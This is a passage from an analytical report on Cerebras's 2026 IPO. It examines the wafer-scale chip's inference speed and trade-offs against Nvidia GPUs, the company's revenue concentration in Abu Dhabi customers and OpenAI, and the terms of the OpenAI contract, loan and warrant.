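The $2 billion figure was out of date when Renaissance Capital repeated it on the day of the filing. The Information had published a better estimate the day before, though it was still well below the $5.55 billion that Cerebras eventually raised. Its report also shows that Cerebras was aiming to raise more before the S-1 was public. Private talks with investors, the calmer market and the OpenAI contract may all have contributed, but the publication of the company's accounts cannot have caused the increase.

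Once investors had the document, they showed early interest of more than $10 billion, Bloomberg reported on 1 May. That was at least two and a half times what Cerebras was then hoping to raise. The company opened its road show on 4 May (Cerebras, 2026).

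## The case against Nvidia: how a wafer-sized chip gains speed and what it gives up

Investors at the May 2026 road show had to judge how much faster Cerebras's machines were than Nvidia's, and what trade-offs that speed required. Cerebras gains its speed by keeping an AI model in memory on the processor, whereas Nvidia's GPUs fetch it from separate memory chips. On-chip memory takes up a lot of silicon, so even a chip the size of a whole wafer holds little of it, and a large model needs many wafers.

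### Why memory speed limits the writing of tokens

A language model consists mainly of weights, or parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. It answers a question in two phases. In the first, called "prefill", the processor works through the user's whole prompt at once. The processor can apply each weight it fetches to hundreds of tokens, so its arithmetic speed limits how fast this phase runs.

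In the second phase, "decode", the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. For every token, the processor has to fetch the model's weights again, and it uses each weight only once. The arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data (Patel and Singh, 2026, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*).

The two phases run at very different speeds. In *MLSYS·IM*, a mathematical model of AI hardware (Janapa Reddi, 2026), two of Nvidia's older H100 GPUs running an AI model with 70 billion parameters read a prompt at about 7,066 tokens a second but write the response at only about 48.

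The amount of data behind each token sets an upper limit on the writing speed for one user:

**tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token**

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that the memory can deliver each second. The bytes read per token include the weights and the stored context, a record of all earlier tokens that saves the model from processing them again. In a short conversation, the weights make up almost all of those bytes.

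### The ceiling for a model of 70 billion parameters

A model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each has 140 gigabytes (GB) of weights. Nvidia's B200, the product with which Cerebras compares its own, reads its memory at 8 terabytes (8,000 GB) a second. The WSE-3 reads its on-chip memory at 21 petabytes (21 million GB) a second. The formula gives these ceilings:

- **B200:** 8,000 ÷ 140 = 57 tokens a second
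- **WSE-3:** 21,000,000 ÷ 140 = 150,000 tokens a second

In practice, GPUs reach about half their theoretical maximum speed. Janapa Reddi calculates that the two H100s need 20.9 milliseconds just to read the weights, but in published measurements each token takes 40 to 50 milliseconds in total. The GPUs also have to read the context, exchange results and wait for the software that schedules their work.

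An operator can raise the GPU ceiling by splitting the model across several GPUs that each read their share at the same time. Eight B200s would have a ceiling of 457 tokens a second, before any time lost exchanging results. The factor of 2,625 between the two bandwidths compares single processors, but most operators run large models on several.

The WSE-3 falls much further short of its ceiling than a GPU does, partly because the model does not fit on one wafer. The weights take up 140 GB and each wafer has 44 GB of memory, so the weights alone need at least four wafers. If each wafer holds a quarter of the model's layers, a token has to pass through all four in turn, so the extra wafers do not raise the ceiling for a single user.

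At 150,000 tokens a second, each token would take 6.7 microseconds. Moving data from one WSE-3 to the next takes about 5 microseconds, according to 凤凰网's *30倍速度碾压英伟达GPU！Cerebras发布CS-4加速器* (2026), a Chinese news report. Four transfers per token, including the return to the first wafer, would add 20 microseconds and reduce the maximum speed to about 37,500 tokens a second.

Coordination within each wafer takes even more time. *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* (Belli and De Sensi, 2026) describes the WSE-3 as having about 900,000 small processing cores, each able to exchange data only with its four immediate neighbours. Results have to travel across the wafer from core to core, and each layer of the model needs the results of the previous layer.

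*MeshRT*, a 2026 paper by He, Xu and colleagues on software for wafer-sized chips, puts the time to send a message to all cores at 100 to 1,000 clock cycles. Its figures imply that a wafer generates roughly 2,000 to 4,000 tokens a second on the open models tested, or one token every few tenths of a millisecond. Once memory is no longer the bottleneck, delays like these limit speed, which is why a 2,625-fold advantage in memory bandwidth gives a far smaller advantage in speed.

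### How a wafer becomes one chip

Each copy of the circuit on a wafer is called a die. Makers of GPU systems join separate chips with cables and switches, but Cerebras has its manufacturer, TSMC, add wiring across the gaps between neighbouring dies while the wafer is still in the factory. The dies then work as a single processor of 46,225 square millimetres, a square with sides of 21.5 centimetres. The largest known chip before Cerebras's measured about 840 square millimetres.

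Earlier attempts to sell such a chip had failed because of flaws, which occur in unpredictable places on every wafer. On an ordinary wafer, a flaw spoils one chip, which the maker throws away or sells as a weaker model. Larger chips are more likely to contain a flaw, and a chip the size of a wafer is almost certain to have several.

Cerebras deals with this by making the cores very small and including spares. The wafer has 900,000 cores, which works out to about 0.05 square millimetres each, so a flaw disables only a tiny part of the processor. The system identifies a faulty core, switches it off, routes data around it and uses a spare in its place. Makers of memory chips already used spares in this way, but Cerebras believes it was the first to do so for a processor.

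The small cores also account for the bandwidth. Each has 48 kilobytes of memory beside its arithmetic unit and moves only about 23 gigabytes a second, but all 900,000 can work at once, for a total of 21 petabytes a second. The drawback is that the cores share no memory, so a core that needs data from elsewhere has to wait for a message.

### What the prospectus compares

In its prospectus, Cerebras compares the WSE-3 with the B200 in four ways. The B200 is a package of two chips with separate memory beside them, and the comparisons do not all use the same parts of it. The B200 figures below follow from Cerebras's ratios.

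| Cerebras's claim | WSE-3 | B200 | Part of the B200 counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 times larger | 46,225 mm² | about 800 mm² | one of the two chips |
| 19 times more transistors | 4 trillion | about 210 billion | both chips |
| 250 times more on-chip memory | 44 GB | about 0.18 GB | both chips, without the separate memory |
| 2,625 times more memory bandwidth | 21 petabytes a second | 8 terabytes a second | the separate memory |

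The wafer is 58 times larger than the B200 chip, but only 29 times larger than the whole B200 package. Cerebras openly says that it uses the "chip" to compare size and the "package" to compare memory, but a quick reader could easily miss the difference.

The bandwidth comparison is between the wafer's on-chip memory and Nvidia's off-chip memory. This is reasonable for generating tokens, because it compares the memory where each system stores the model's weights, but only if the whole model fits on the wafers.

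The comparison of memory capacity is much less useful because it leaves out the B200's separate memory, which holds about 180 GB and is where a GPU keeps nearly all of a model. With that memory included, one B200 package holds about four times as much as a wafer. Cerebras does count the separate memory when it compares memory speed, where its slowness favors the wafer.

Cerebras also says its design saves power because data travels a shorter distance. Patel and Singh report that on an older generation of chips, fetching 64 bits from off-chip memory used 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules of energy, while a calculation on the chip used a few picojoules. These figures suggest that keeping data on the chip saves energy, but they do not show that a Cerebras system is cheaper to run, because the energy used per token also depends on how many users share the machine.

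### Speed tests in 2026

Cerebras claims its systems are up to 15 times as fast as GPU systems, based on tests with leading open-source models. Anyone can download and run these models, so outsiders can time the same model on different machines. According to *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* (Burke, 2026), a research note on the April filing, Feldman claimed in a newspaper interview that Cerebras's chips were up to 25 times as fast at decode.

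Such ratios depend heavily on how the operator has set up the GPUs. A GPU that serves many people at once is slower for each of them, and an operator who wants cheap tokens will accept that. Cerebras looks faster when compared with a GPU service of this kind than when compared with GPUs tuned for speed.

In an independent test published for a computing conference held in Prague from 29 September to 2 October 2026, He and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh and Microsoft Research compared a commercial wafer-scale processor with Nvidia's H200. Only Cerebras has brought a wafer-scale processor to market. The researchers ran four open models on both chips: OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5 with 35 billion and 9 billion. The H200 took 4.5 to 7.0 times as long per token as the wafer.

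This confirms a large advantage, though a smaller one than Cerebras advertises. The two results are compatible, because Cerebras quotes a maximum and He and colleagues used their own software, not the company's. The comparison favours Cerebras because it uses the H200, which is a generation older than the B200. The B200's memory is about two thirds faster, so the gap with that chip would probably have been narrower.

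He and colleagues also estimated the total output of a group of H200s that uses about as much power as the wafer. By that estimate, the wafer generates 1.7 to 13.0 times as many tokens as the group when each user needs a fast answer. They assumed that output rises in proportion to the number of GPUs, which favors Nvidia.

Commercial services provide similar evidence. OpenAI runs a coding model, Codex-Spark, on Cerebras machines at more than 1,000 tokens a second, according to He and colleagues. OpenAI has also previewed a service that runs its GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard speed. But OpenAI has reportedly used Nvidia chips for a fast mode too, so not every fast service is evidence for Cerebras.

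The WSE-3's speed advantage can be much larger outside language models. Belli and De Sensi found it up to 342 times as fast as an Nvidia A100 at a type of calculation common in weather and fluid simulations. In these calculations each core needs data mainly from its neighbours, which suits the wafer's layout. The A100 is also several years older than the WSE-3. The result supports the Cerebras founders' remark about "exotic" workloads, for which they claim speeds more than 1,000 times higher, but it is weak evidence of the chip's speed on chatbots or coding tools.

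All these ratios for language models measure how fast a model writes tokens, but a user also waits for it to read the prompt. If a coding tool sends 20,000 tokens of code and gets 200 tokens back, reading takes 2.8 seconds and writing takes 4.2 seconds at the H100 speeds in Janapa Reddi's example. Writing 15 times as fast would cut the total from 7.0 seconds to 3.1, little more than a twofold gain. The benefit is greatest when a model writes far more than it reads.

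### Large models and long contexts

The small memory of each wafer matters most for the largest models. Burke writes that a model with 2 trillion parameters needs 23 wafers, which together hold 1,012 GB. That is enough only if each parameter is compressed to half a byte, and it leaves almost no room for users' contexts. At 2 bytes per parameter, the model would need 91 wafers. Six B200 packages could hold the compressed version and 23 could hold the uncompressed one, but they would generate text far more slowly.

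Long contexts add to the problem. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Patel and Singh calculate that the stored context takes up 1.3 GB after about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB after 128,000. One long conversation can fill almost an entire wafer. The four wafers in the earlier example have 36 GB left after loading the weights, which is enough for about 26 short conversations but not for one of 128,000 tokens, which would require a fifth wafer.

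Newer models store their context more compactly. Patel and Singh describe one method, introduced by the Chinese company DeepSeek, that cuts the space needed to roughly a tenth of what the original design required. Compressing the weights also saves space, and it raises the maximum speed because the processor has fewer bytes to read. GPUs benefit from the same techniques, but Cerebras needs them more.

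### Many users at once and the price of a token

The cost of producing a token is roughly the machine's hourly running cost divided by the number of tokens it generates for all users in that hour. A machine that is very fast for one user can still produce expensive tokens if it serves few users.

GPUs lower the cost by "batching", which means fetching the weights once to write a token for every user in a group. Only the contexts differ between users, so with 16 short conversations a B200 would read about 161 GB at each step instead of 141 GB. Its ceiling would fall from 57 to about 50 tokens a second for each user, but its total output would rise to about 790 tokens a second, cutting the cost per token by more than 90%.

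Cerebras also needs to serve several users at once. When a model is spread over four wafers, a single user's token occupies one wafer while the other three wait. The operator has to give the idle wafers other users' tokens, so a model on 23 wafers needs at least 23 streams of work to keep them all busy. Each user takes up some of the scarce memory.

Wafers are also harder to share among users. People's answers differ in length, so places in a batch become free at different times. The server controlling a GPU tracks and fills these places. On a wafer, the updates have to reach about 900,000 cores that share no memory. A round trip to the controlling server takes about 7,000 clock cycles, and the wafer may need hundreds of such decisions for one token. A study by He and colleagues found that this waiting could take up 65% to 78% of the time for each step.

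The simple alternative is to fix the group in advance and treat every answer as if it were as long as the longest. The wafer then keeps computing for users whose answers have already ended. With only eight users, He and colleagues found that this wasted 45% to 52% of the computing on ordinary chat conversations and up to 68% on a set of long reasoning tasks.

Many recent models use a design called "mixture of experts", in which each token needs only some of the weights. This speeds up decode because fewer weights have to be read. But it also creates another difficulty for the wafer, which has to redirect its data while the model is running because the choice of weights is not known beforehand.

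He and colleagues wrote software that prepares each core for these decisions before the model starts. It increased total output by up to 56 times compared with WaferLLM, the best earlier research software for wafers, and made each token only 7.6% to 9.5% slower. Part of the cost disadvantage therefore comes from software and can shrink without a new chip. It is uncertain how much Cerebras could gain, because the comparison was with another research system, not the software Cerebras uses for its customers.

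He and colleagues call the cost premium of existing wafer systems "unsustainably high". Cerebras argues in its prospectus that speed can lower operating costs. Neither statement is a price comparison, which would need to use the same model, speed and context length. Some buyers will pay extra for speed. Anthropic, for example, sells a fast mode for its Claude Opus model that runs at about 2.5 times the normal speed.

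### What happens when the weights come from outside

Cerebras machines can also keep the weights in a separate memory unit and stream them to the wafer layer by layer. A model of any size can then run on one wafer, but the weights have to pass through a much slower connection.

Janapa Reddi estimates how fast this arrangement would run a model with 180 billion parameters, or 360 GB of weights. Five H100s reading in parallel would need 21.5 milliseconds per token. The WSE-3 would need 300 milliseconds, 14 times as long, and so would produce just over three tokens a second. The WSE-3 figure assumes a connection speed of 1.2 terabytes a second, because Cerebras has not published the real one.

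In the calculation, a WSE-3 that has to stream its weights is slower than the GPUs it is meant to beat. This result does not apply to a service that keeps the weights on the wafers, which would take nine wafers for this model. The speed advantage therefore depends entirely on having enough wafers.

Janapa Reddi also finds that the streaming wafer does far better with an enormous batch. With about 41,700 users, it would write 139,000 tokens a second in total, as many as some 15,000 H100s. The comparison overstates the wafer's advantage in two ways. First, each group of five H100s serves only one user, although batching would multiply their output too. Second, the wafer's 44 GB of memory, shared among 41,700 users, gives each about one megabyte, which holds only about three tokens of context for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The batch therefore could not consist of ordinary conversations,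 though it might suit some other kind of processing.

### Nvidia's deal with Groq

In December 2025, Nvidia responded to the demand for fast inference by agreeing a deal worth about $20 billion with Groq, a chip company that also keeps models in on-chip memory. Burke describes the deal as a "quasi-acquisition" combined with a technology licence.

Nvidia planned to use Groq's chips in Vera Rubin, the generation of computers after the B200, with deliveries in 2026. In these systems, Rubin GPUs process the prompt and Groq chips generate the answer. Each type of chip does the work that suits it, and the customer buys both from Nvidia.

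The deal is strong evidence that Cerebras was right about the technology, because Nvidia would be unlikely to have spent $20 billion on chips with on-chip memory if its GPUs could match them at decode. It also means Cerebras can no longer assume that Nvidia will sell only GPUs. Cerebras's claim to be up to 15 times as fast is based on a comparison with GPU systems, so buyers can't use it to judge how Cerebras compares with a rack that includes Groq chips.

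Cerebras still has the advantage of larger chips. Burke estimates that a model with 2 trillion parameters would need 2,000 of Groq's small chips, compared with 23 of Cerebras's wafers. With Groq's chips, data would have to cross many more connections, and each crossing takes time. Nvidia, however, has long experience of linking large numbers of chips.

Nvidia's other strength is its software, because most AI developers already use CUDA, its system for programming GPUs. Cerebras says its customers do not need CUDA, because its own compiler automatically fits models written in PyTorch, a common programming framework, to the wafer. Burke's firm, Futurum, thinks Cerebras has to develop its software further before it offers a full alternative. In the firm's survey of companies' preferred suppliers of AI chips, 85.1% named Nvidia and 11.9% named Cerebras.

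Burke expected the market for separate Cerebras machines to narrow significantly if Vera Rubin could deliver similar performance within Nvidia's existing software. He wrote this in April 2026, before the Vera Rubin systems had shipped.

### The CS-4

Cerebras announced its next system, the CS-4, on 18 August 2026, three months after the IPO. It contains three processors instead of one. Cerebras promises up to twice the speed per wafer and inference up to 30 times as fast as on GPUs (*The Fastest AI Just Got Faster*, 2026).

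The new processor, the WSE-3 Turbo, is a faster version of the WSE-3, not a new generation. It has the same area, core count and 44 GB of memory, and TSMC makes it with the same 5-nanometre process, according to ServerNews' *Cerebras представила ИИ-стойки CS-4 с тремя разогнанными царь-ускорителями WSE-3 Turbo* (2026), a Russian trade report.

| | CS-3 | CS-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 1 | 3 |
| On-chip memory | 44 GB | 132 GB |
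| Memory bandwidth | 21 petabytes a second | 129.6 petabytes a second |
| Bandwidth per wafer | 21 petabytes a second | 43.2 petabytes a second |
| Delay between wafers | about 5 microseconds | about 2 microseconds |

Much of the improvement comes from the equipment around the wafer. 凤凰网 reports that the power converters now sit about half a millimetre from the processor, compared with about 50 on a typical GPU board. Cerebras also halved the number of components and says installation takes hours instead of days. The rack has no conventional network switches, which reduces delays further, according to Открытые системы's *Cerebras ускоряет ИИ-вычисления с помощью процессоров размером с кремниевую пластину* (2026).

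Cerebras measured more than 4,400 tokens a second for one user on the larger GPT-OSS model, which it said was up to 30 times as fast as GPU systems. That implies the GPUs in the comparison produced about 147 tokens a second. GPT-OSS is also a favourable choice because, as a mixture-of-experts model, it uses only about 5 billion of its roughly 120 billion parameters for each token. A model of the same size that used all its parameters would run more slowly.

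The company also claims up to ten times the output per watt of the CS-3. Doubling the bandwidth cannot explain a gain that large. Much of it probably comes from larger batches and from using other chips to read prompts, although Cerebras's headline figure does not separate these effects.

The CS-4 does not increase the memory of each wafer. Its three wafers hold 132 GB, slightly less than the 140 GB that the 70-billion-parameter model needs at 2 bytes per parameter. The compressed 2-trillion-parameter model would still need 23 wafers, or eight racks. Each rack draws 125 to 135 kilowatts, so eight would draw about a megawatt. Cerebras says the system supports models with more than 50 trillion parameters, but storing a 50-trillion-parameter model on the wafers would take about 190 racks, even if it were compressed.

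Cerebras planned to start deliveries in the third quarter of 2026. Customers can use AMD GPUs to read prompts (prefill) and use the wafers only to write responses (decode). This option follows a July partnership between the two companies. *AMD and Cerebras partner on low-latency, high-throughput AI inference* (Shilov, 2026) compared the partnership to Nvidia's use of Groq. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, planned a similar combination with its own chips. Cerebras says in its prospectus that the wafer would be the fastest processor for both phases, but it accepts that its lead is much greater in decode. Using wafers for prefill would use expensive on-chip memory for work that needs little bandwidth and that GPUs already do well.

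## Who pays Cerebras: the shares of G42, MBZUAI, OpenAI and others

Two buyers in Abu Dhabi have provided most of Cerebras's revenue in recent years. G42, whose planned stake led to the CFIUS review, accounted for about 83% of it in 2023, according to Asplund's *Cerebras vs Nvidia*, and 85% in 2024. Its share fell to 24% in 2025. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) became the largest customer that year with 62%, 7wData reported.

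Customer concentration is the share of revenue that comes from one or a few customers. When it is high, one cancelled order can remove much of a company's income, and a dominant customer can press for lower prices. Sacra's *cerebras systems* attributes pressure on Cerebras's profit margins in early 2024 to volume discounts for G42.

The table gives each customer's share of revenue, with the dollar amount in brackets. Most of the amounts are the share multiplied by total revenue. Cerebras rounds the shares to whole percentages, so the amounts are approximate.

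| Period | Total revenue | G42 | MBZUAI | OpenAI | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | $136.4m | 87% ($119.1m) | in "all others" | – | 13% ($17.3m) |
| Full year 2024 | $290.3m | 85% ($246.8m) | in "all others" | – | 15% ($43.5m) |
| First quarter of 2025 | $99.5m | 64% ($63.7m) | 24% ($23.9m) | – | 12% ($11.9m) |
| Full year 2025 | $510.0m | 24% ($122.4m) | 62% ($316.2m) | – | 14% ($71.4m) |
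| First quarter of 2026 | $193.4m | 11% ($21.3m) | 63% ($121.8m) | 9% ($16.9m) | 17% ($33.4m) |

The two first-quarter rows come from Cerebras' *Form 10-Q* (2026), its first quarterly report as a listed company, in which it calls its two largest customers A and B. Customer A must be MBZUAI, because it owed 78% of the unpaid invoices at the end of 2025, which matches the university's known share. Customer B is related to Customer A, as G42 is to MBZUAI, which suggests that Customer B is G42.

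Customers other than G42 and MBZUAI paid Cerebras $43.5 million in 2024 and $71.4 million in 2025. That 64% increase was slower than the company's overall revenue growth of 76%. G42 and MBZUAI accounted for about $192 million, or 87%, of the $220 million increase in Cerebras's revenue in 2025.

### How closely G42 and MBZUAI are connected

Cerebras states in its accounts that G42 and MBZUAI are related parties to each other. Under US accounting rules, two organisations are related if one can control or significantly influence the other, or if a third party can do so to both. The label does not mean that they decide their purchases together.

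G42 and MBZUAI work together on AI. Cerebras announced that G42's subsidiary Inception and IFM, an MBZUAI institute, developed the Arabic language model Jais 2 and trained and ran it on Cerebras machines. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, backs G42, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO*.

Cerebras's main source of revenue switched abruptly from G42 to MBZUAI in 2025. G42 provided 64% of revenue in the first quarter. From April to December, it provided about 14% and MBZUAI about 71%, calculated by subtracting the first quarter from the full-year figures. CFIUS released the companies from its review on 27 March, after they agreed to drop G42's purchase commitments.

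This timing fits the suspicion that orders moved from G42 to a related but less politically controversial buyer, but doesn't prove it. MBZUAI trains its own large models and had reasons to buy computing power, and Cerebras's accounts don't show that MBZUAI took over orders from G42.

G42 had agreed to buy $1.43 billion of systems and services, according to Sacra's *Cerebras Revenue Concentrated in G42*, much of it for Condor Galaxy, a series of supercomputers the two companies built together. From July 2024 to March 2026, Cerebras recorded only about $271 million of revenue from G42. Adding all its revenue from MBZUAI in 2025 and early 2026 brings the total to about $709 million, about half the original commitment. Revenue can lag behind orders by years, but G42's case shows that a signed commitment can shrink before it becomes revenue.

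Cerebras's breakdown of revenue by region hides much of its dependence on Abu Dhabi because it is based on customers' billing addresses. In the first quarter of 2025, Cerebras recorded $24.6 million from Europe, the Middle East and Africa, barely more than MBZUAI alone contributed. That total is too small to include G42's $63.7 million, so Cerebras must have billed nearly all of that in the United States. The two Abu Dhabi customers supplied 88% of revenue that quarter, but the regional table alone would suggest that the Emirates supplied at most 25%.

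### Was the customer base repositioned?

Analysts disagreed about how much had changed. Sacra's *OpenAI's side chip* said Cerebras had offset its reliance on G42 by signing MBZUAI, OpenAI and AWS. TechInsights' *Cerebras S-1, Episode Two* (2026), written four days after the April filing, listed customer concentration among the problems still unaddressed.

A simple index helps to test these views. It squares each customer's percentage share and adds up the results:

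**index = (share 1)² + (share 2)² + (share 3)² + …**

Customer concentration can be scored by squaring each customer's percentage share of revenue and adding the results, which gives large customers much more weight than small ones. A company with a single customer scores 10,000, and one with ten equal customers scores 1,000. For 2025, G42 and MBZUAI together contribute 62² + 24² = 4,420 if counted separately, or 86² = 7,396 if counted as one customer.

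| Period | G42 and MBZUAI counted separately | G42 and MBZUAI counted as one |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7,225 | 7,225 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 4,672 | 7,744 |
| 2025 | 4,420 | 7,396 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4,166 | 5,552 |

The calculation excludes customers in the "all others" column. Each provided less than 10% of revenue, so together they could add at most about 150 points to any figure.

Cerebras's customer concentration index falls 39% from 2024 to 2025 if G42 and MBZUAI are counted separately, but concentration rises slightly if they are counted as one customer, because their joint share of revenue goes from 85% to 86%. Even that rise is uncertain, because Cerebras lists only customers that reach 10% of revenue, so the 2024 figure covers G42 alone. If MBZUAI had provided 5% of revenue that year, the joint share would have fallen from 90% to 86%.

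Whether to count G42 and MBZUAI separately or as one customer depends on the risk. G42's past ties to Huawei were a problem specific to G42, and Cerebras did reduce its exposure to that problem. But a change in US export rules for the Emirates, or a decision in Abu Dhabi to spend less on AI, could reduce sales to both customers at once. Counting them as one is therefore better for an investor worried about losing most of the company's revenue, and by that method the repositioning had not yet happened in 2025.

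### Unpaid invoices

Receivables, the invoices customers have yet to pay, were just as concentrated. G42 owed 91.0% of them at the end of 2024, and MBZUAI owed 77.9% at the end of 2025. Some analysts have confused MBZUAI's share of receivables with its share of revenue. *OpenAI's side chip*, for example, attributes 78% of Cerebras's 2025 sales to MBZUAI, but the correct share is 62%.

Cerebras would have lost a modest amount if MBZUAI had failed to pay. Receivables were $50.4 million at the end of 2025, so MBZUAI owed about $39 million, or roughly 45 days of its purchases that year. Cerebras also held $354 million in customer deposits, seven times its total receivables. The larger danger was that MBZUAI might stop ordering.

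By the end of March 2026, MBZUAI's share of Cerebras's receivables had fallen to 41%, and G42's was 13%. A customer identified only as Customer C owed 32%, or about $20 million, although it had provided less than 10% of the quarter's revenue. Customer C could be OpenAI, but Cerebras had credited $21.7 million of OpenAI's bills against a loan from OpenAI, which makes a large unpaid balance less likely.

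### The smaller customers

The glossary in Cerebras's prospectus gives "customers" two meanings. In the accounts, customers are the parties that Cerebras invoices. Elsewhere, they are usually "end customers", the organisations that use the computing, even if they buy it through someone else. Cerebras may therefore not directly invoice a well-known organisation named in the description of its business.

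The early buyers were national laboratories and industrial companies such as the drug maker GSK and the oil company TotalEnergies. By 2024 they were buying few machines. G42 accounted for 97% of hardware revenue in the first half of that year, which leaves about $3 million from all other hardware customers combined. Most of the $17.3 million that Cerebras earned outside G42 in those six months must therefore have come from cloud computing and other services.

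Inference brought in a different group of customers. Windsurf and Cognition use Cerebras for AI coding tools, where programmers notice delays. Asplund says these tools run at more than 950 tokens a second. Meta uses Cerebras in a service that offers its Llama models to outside developers, and 7wData also lists IBM and the French AI company Mistral as customers.

No customer other than G42 and MBZUAI, both in Abu Dhabi, accounted for as much as 10% of Cerebras's 2025 revenue, or $51 million. Tom's Hardware describes the remaining 14% of revenue as coming from a fragmented group of buyers.

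Cerebras's customer list grew after the IPO. In its second-quarter results, Cerebras (2026) named the security company CrowdStrike alongside OpenAI, AWS and AMD as customers and partners. According to a report on Webull about the August earnings call, other customers included the design software company Figma, the payments company Block, the research service AlphaSense and the app-building company Lovable.

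The Webull account also mentions six deals of "more than $30 million" signed in the second quarter. It is unclear whether that figure covers each deal or all six together. The six would be worth at least $180 million in the first case, two and a half times what all the smaller customers paid in 2025, and would average at least $5 million in the second. Either way, the revenue could be spread over several years.

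### Contracts signed for 2026 and later

Cerebras responds to the criticism by saying that contracts it has already signed will change its customer mix from 2026 on. In the prospectus, the founders point to the deals with OpenAI and AWS. The quarterly results for 2026 allow a first check of this claim.

In the first quarter, G42 and MBZUAI's joint share fell to 74%, from 88% a year earlier. Their combined purchases rose by 63% to $143 million, but other customers' purchases grew faster. OpenAI contributed $16.9 million in its first quarter as a customer, and the remaining customers' purchases nearly tripled, from about $12 million to $33 million. The concentration index fell by 28% even with G42 and MBZUAI counted as one customer, so this improvement, unlike the one in 2025, does not depend on treating related buyers as separate.

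OpenAI reportedly provided 32% of Cerebras's revenue in the second quarter. Total revenue was $180.1 million, according to the Associated Press, so about $58 million came from OpenAI, more than three times the first-quarter amount.

OpenAI's share also rose because other customers bought less. Revenue from them fell from $176 million to about $122 million. The small customers had provided only $33 million in the first quarter, so losing all of them would not explain the $54 million drop. Revenue from G42 and MBZUAI must therefore have fallen by at least $20 million, and their combined share could not have exceeded 68%.

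Customers' warrants affect these percentages because Cerebras deducts the warrants' cost from revenue as those customers buy computing. Before such adjustments, second-quarter revenue was $209.9 million, about $30 million more than the official figure. If the whole difference related to OpenAI, its share would have been about 42% before the deduction.

The shift seems to have continued in the third quarter. Feldman said that business with OpenAI had grown again and would grow further, according to Sina Finance's *Cerebras Systems首席执行官：OpenAI业务* (2026). That growth puts OpenAI's share at 27% or more of the $210.8 million total revenue reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). Hardware revenue fell to $68.9 million, from $110.6 million in the first quarter. The Abu Dhabi customers had bought most of the machines, so their share probably fell too, although they also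 rent computing.

Cerebras was right that its contracts would reduce its reliance on customers in Abu Dhabi, but its revenue may still be concentrated. At the end of March 2026, the company had $25.0 billion of contracted work still to deliver, about 80% of it for OpenAI. If OpenAI accounted for the same share of revenue, that alone would produce a concentration index of 6,400, higher than in the first quarter of 2026 and not far below the 2024 level.

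Actual revenue should come from a somewhat wider mix of customers than this backlog. According to Webull, the $25.4 billion backlog at the end of June left out AWS and other large cloud companies. Cerebras also expected to record only about 16% of the March backlog as revenue by March 2028. But that is still $4 billion, and the average of $2 billion a year is almost four times the company's total revenue in 2025. If most of it comes from OpenAI, sales to smaller customers would have to grow extremely fast for those customers to keep their present share of revenue.

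Investors had begun to treat OpenAI as Cerebras's most important customer. Prior (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras* on 5 December that this relationship was moving the shares more than any technology partnership announced that month.

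## The OpenAI contract, loan and warrant

OpenAI became Cerebras's most important customer through a Master Relationship Agreement that the companies signed in December 2025 and announced in January 2026. OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity for inference, in a deal Cerebras values at more than $20 billion. OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion and received a warrant for up to 33.4 million Cerebras shares. If the agreement ends, the loan can become due immediately and the warrant expires within days.

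### What OpenAI agreed to buy

AI companies often measure large orders by the electricity the machines can draw, because power is scarce and the number of machines changes with each generation. A CS-4 rack draws 125 to 135 kilowatts. If all 750 megawatts of OpenAI's order went to these racks and none to cooling, the order would amount to 5,600 to 6,000 racks containing about 17,000 to 18,000 wafers.

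Cerebras expects to deliver the capacity in tranches between 2026 and 2028. Each tranche runs for three or four years, and OpenAI can extend it up to a total of five, so a tranche that starts at the end of 2028 could run until the end of 2033. OpenAI pays fees as the tranches arrive and reimburses certain data centre costs. The commitments are "take-or-pay", so OpenAI owes the fees for properly delivered capacity even if it doesn't use it.

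Cerebras must supply the first 750 megawatts, and OpenAI must buy them. OpenAI also has an option to buy another 1.25 gigawatts, for delivery by the end of 2030, which would bring the total to 2 gigawatts. The founders say the two companies will design future models and future Cerebras hardware together.

The machines due from Cerebras between 2026 and 2028 exceed everything it had shipped since its founding by an order of magnitude, according to 虎嗅网's *Cerebras上市市值600亿美元，晶圆级芯片对赌蒸馏速度* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site.

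### Why early reports said $10 billion

The founders' letter in the prospectus says that Cerebras announced a deal worth more than $20 billion in January, but press reports that month put it at about $10 billion. Both figures refer to 750 megawatts, so the amount of computing does not explain the difference. In late September, 杨's *Cerebras涨超10%，Altman称其是OpenAI的“密切合作伙伴”* still gave $10 billion, for a contract running to 2028.

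That end date suggests one explanation, which is that OpenAI will keep paying for years after Cerebras is due to finish its deliveries in 2028. Suppose Cerebras delivers 250 megawatts in the middle of each year from 2026 to 2028, and each tranche runs for three years. By the end of 2028, OpenAI would have paid for 2.5 years of the first tranche, 1.5 of the second and 0.5 of the third. That is 4.5 of 9 years, or $10 billion of the $20 billion. With four-year terms, it would be $7.5 billion.

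The early figure may also have been a minimum. 虎嗅网 wrote "more than $10 billion" in June, which is also true of a $20 billion contract. Both explanations are inferences from the terms, and the first explanation works only if Cerebras delivers faster than it has forecast. The company expected only about $4 billion of revenue from all its contracts by March 2028, but in the example OpenAI alone would provide $5.6 billion.

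### OpenAI's right to leave and the ban on serving rivals

Cerebras has to deliver each tranche by a set date, in a specified number of data centres, each with a minimum capacity. If it misses the dates, or if its service fails badly enough, OpenAI may terminate part or all of the agreement. The $20 billion therefore depends on Cerebras meeting these terms.

An exclusivity clause also bars Cerebras from supporting, working with or selling certain products and services to "certain named competitors" of OpenAI. Cerebras warns in its prospectus that such clauses may keep it from doing business with leading AI companies and widening its customer base.

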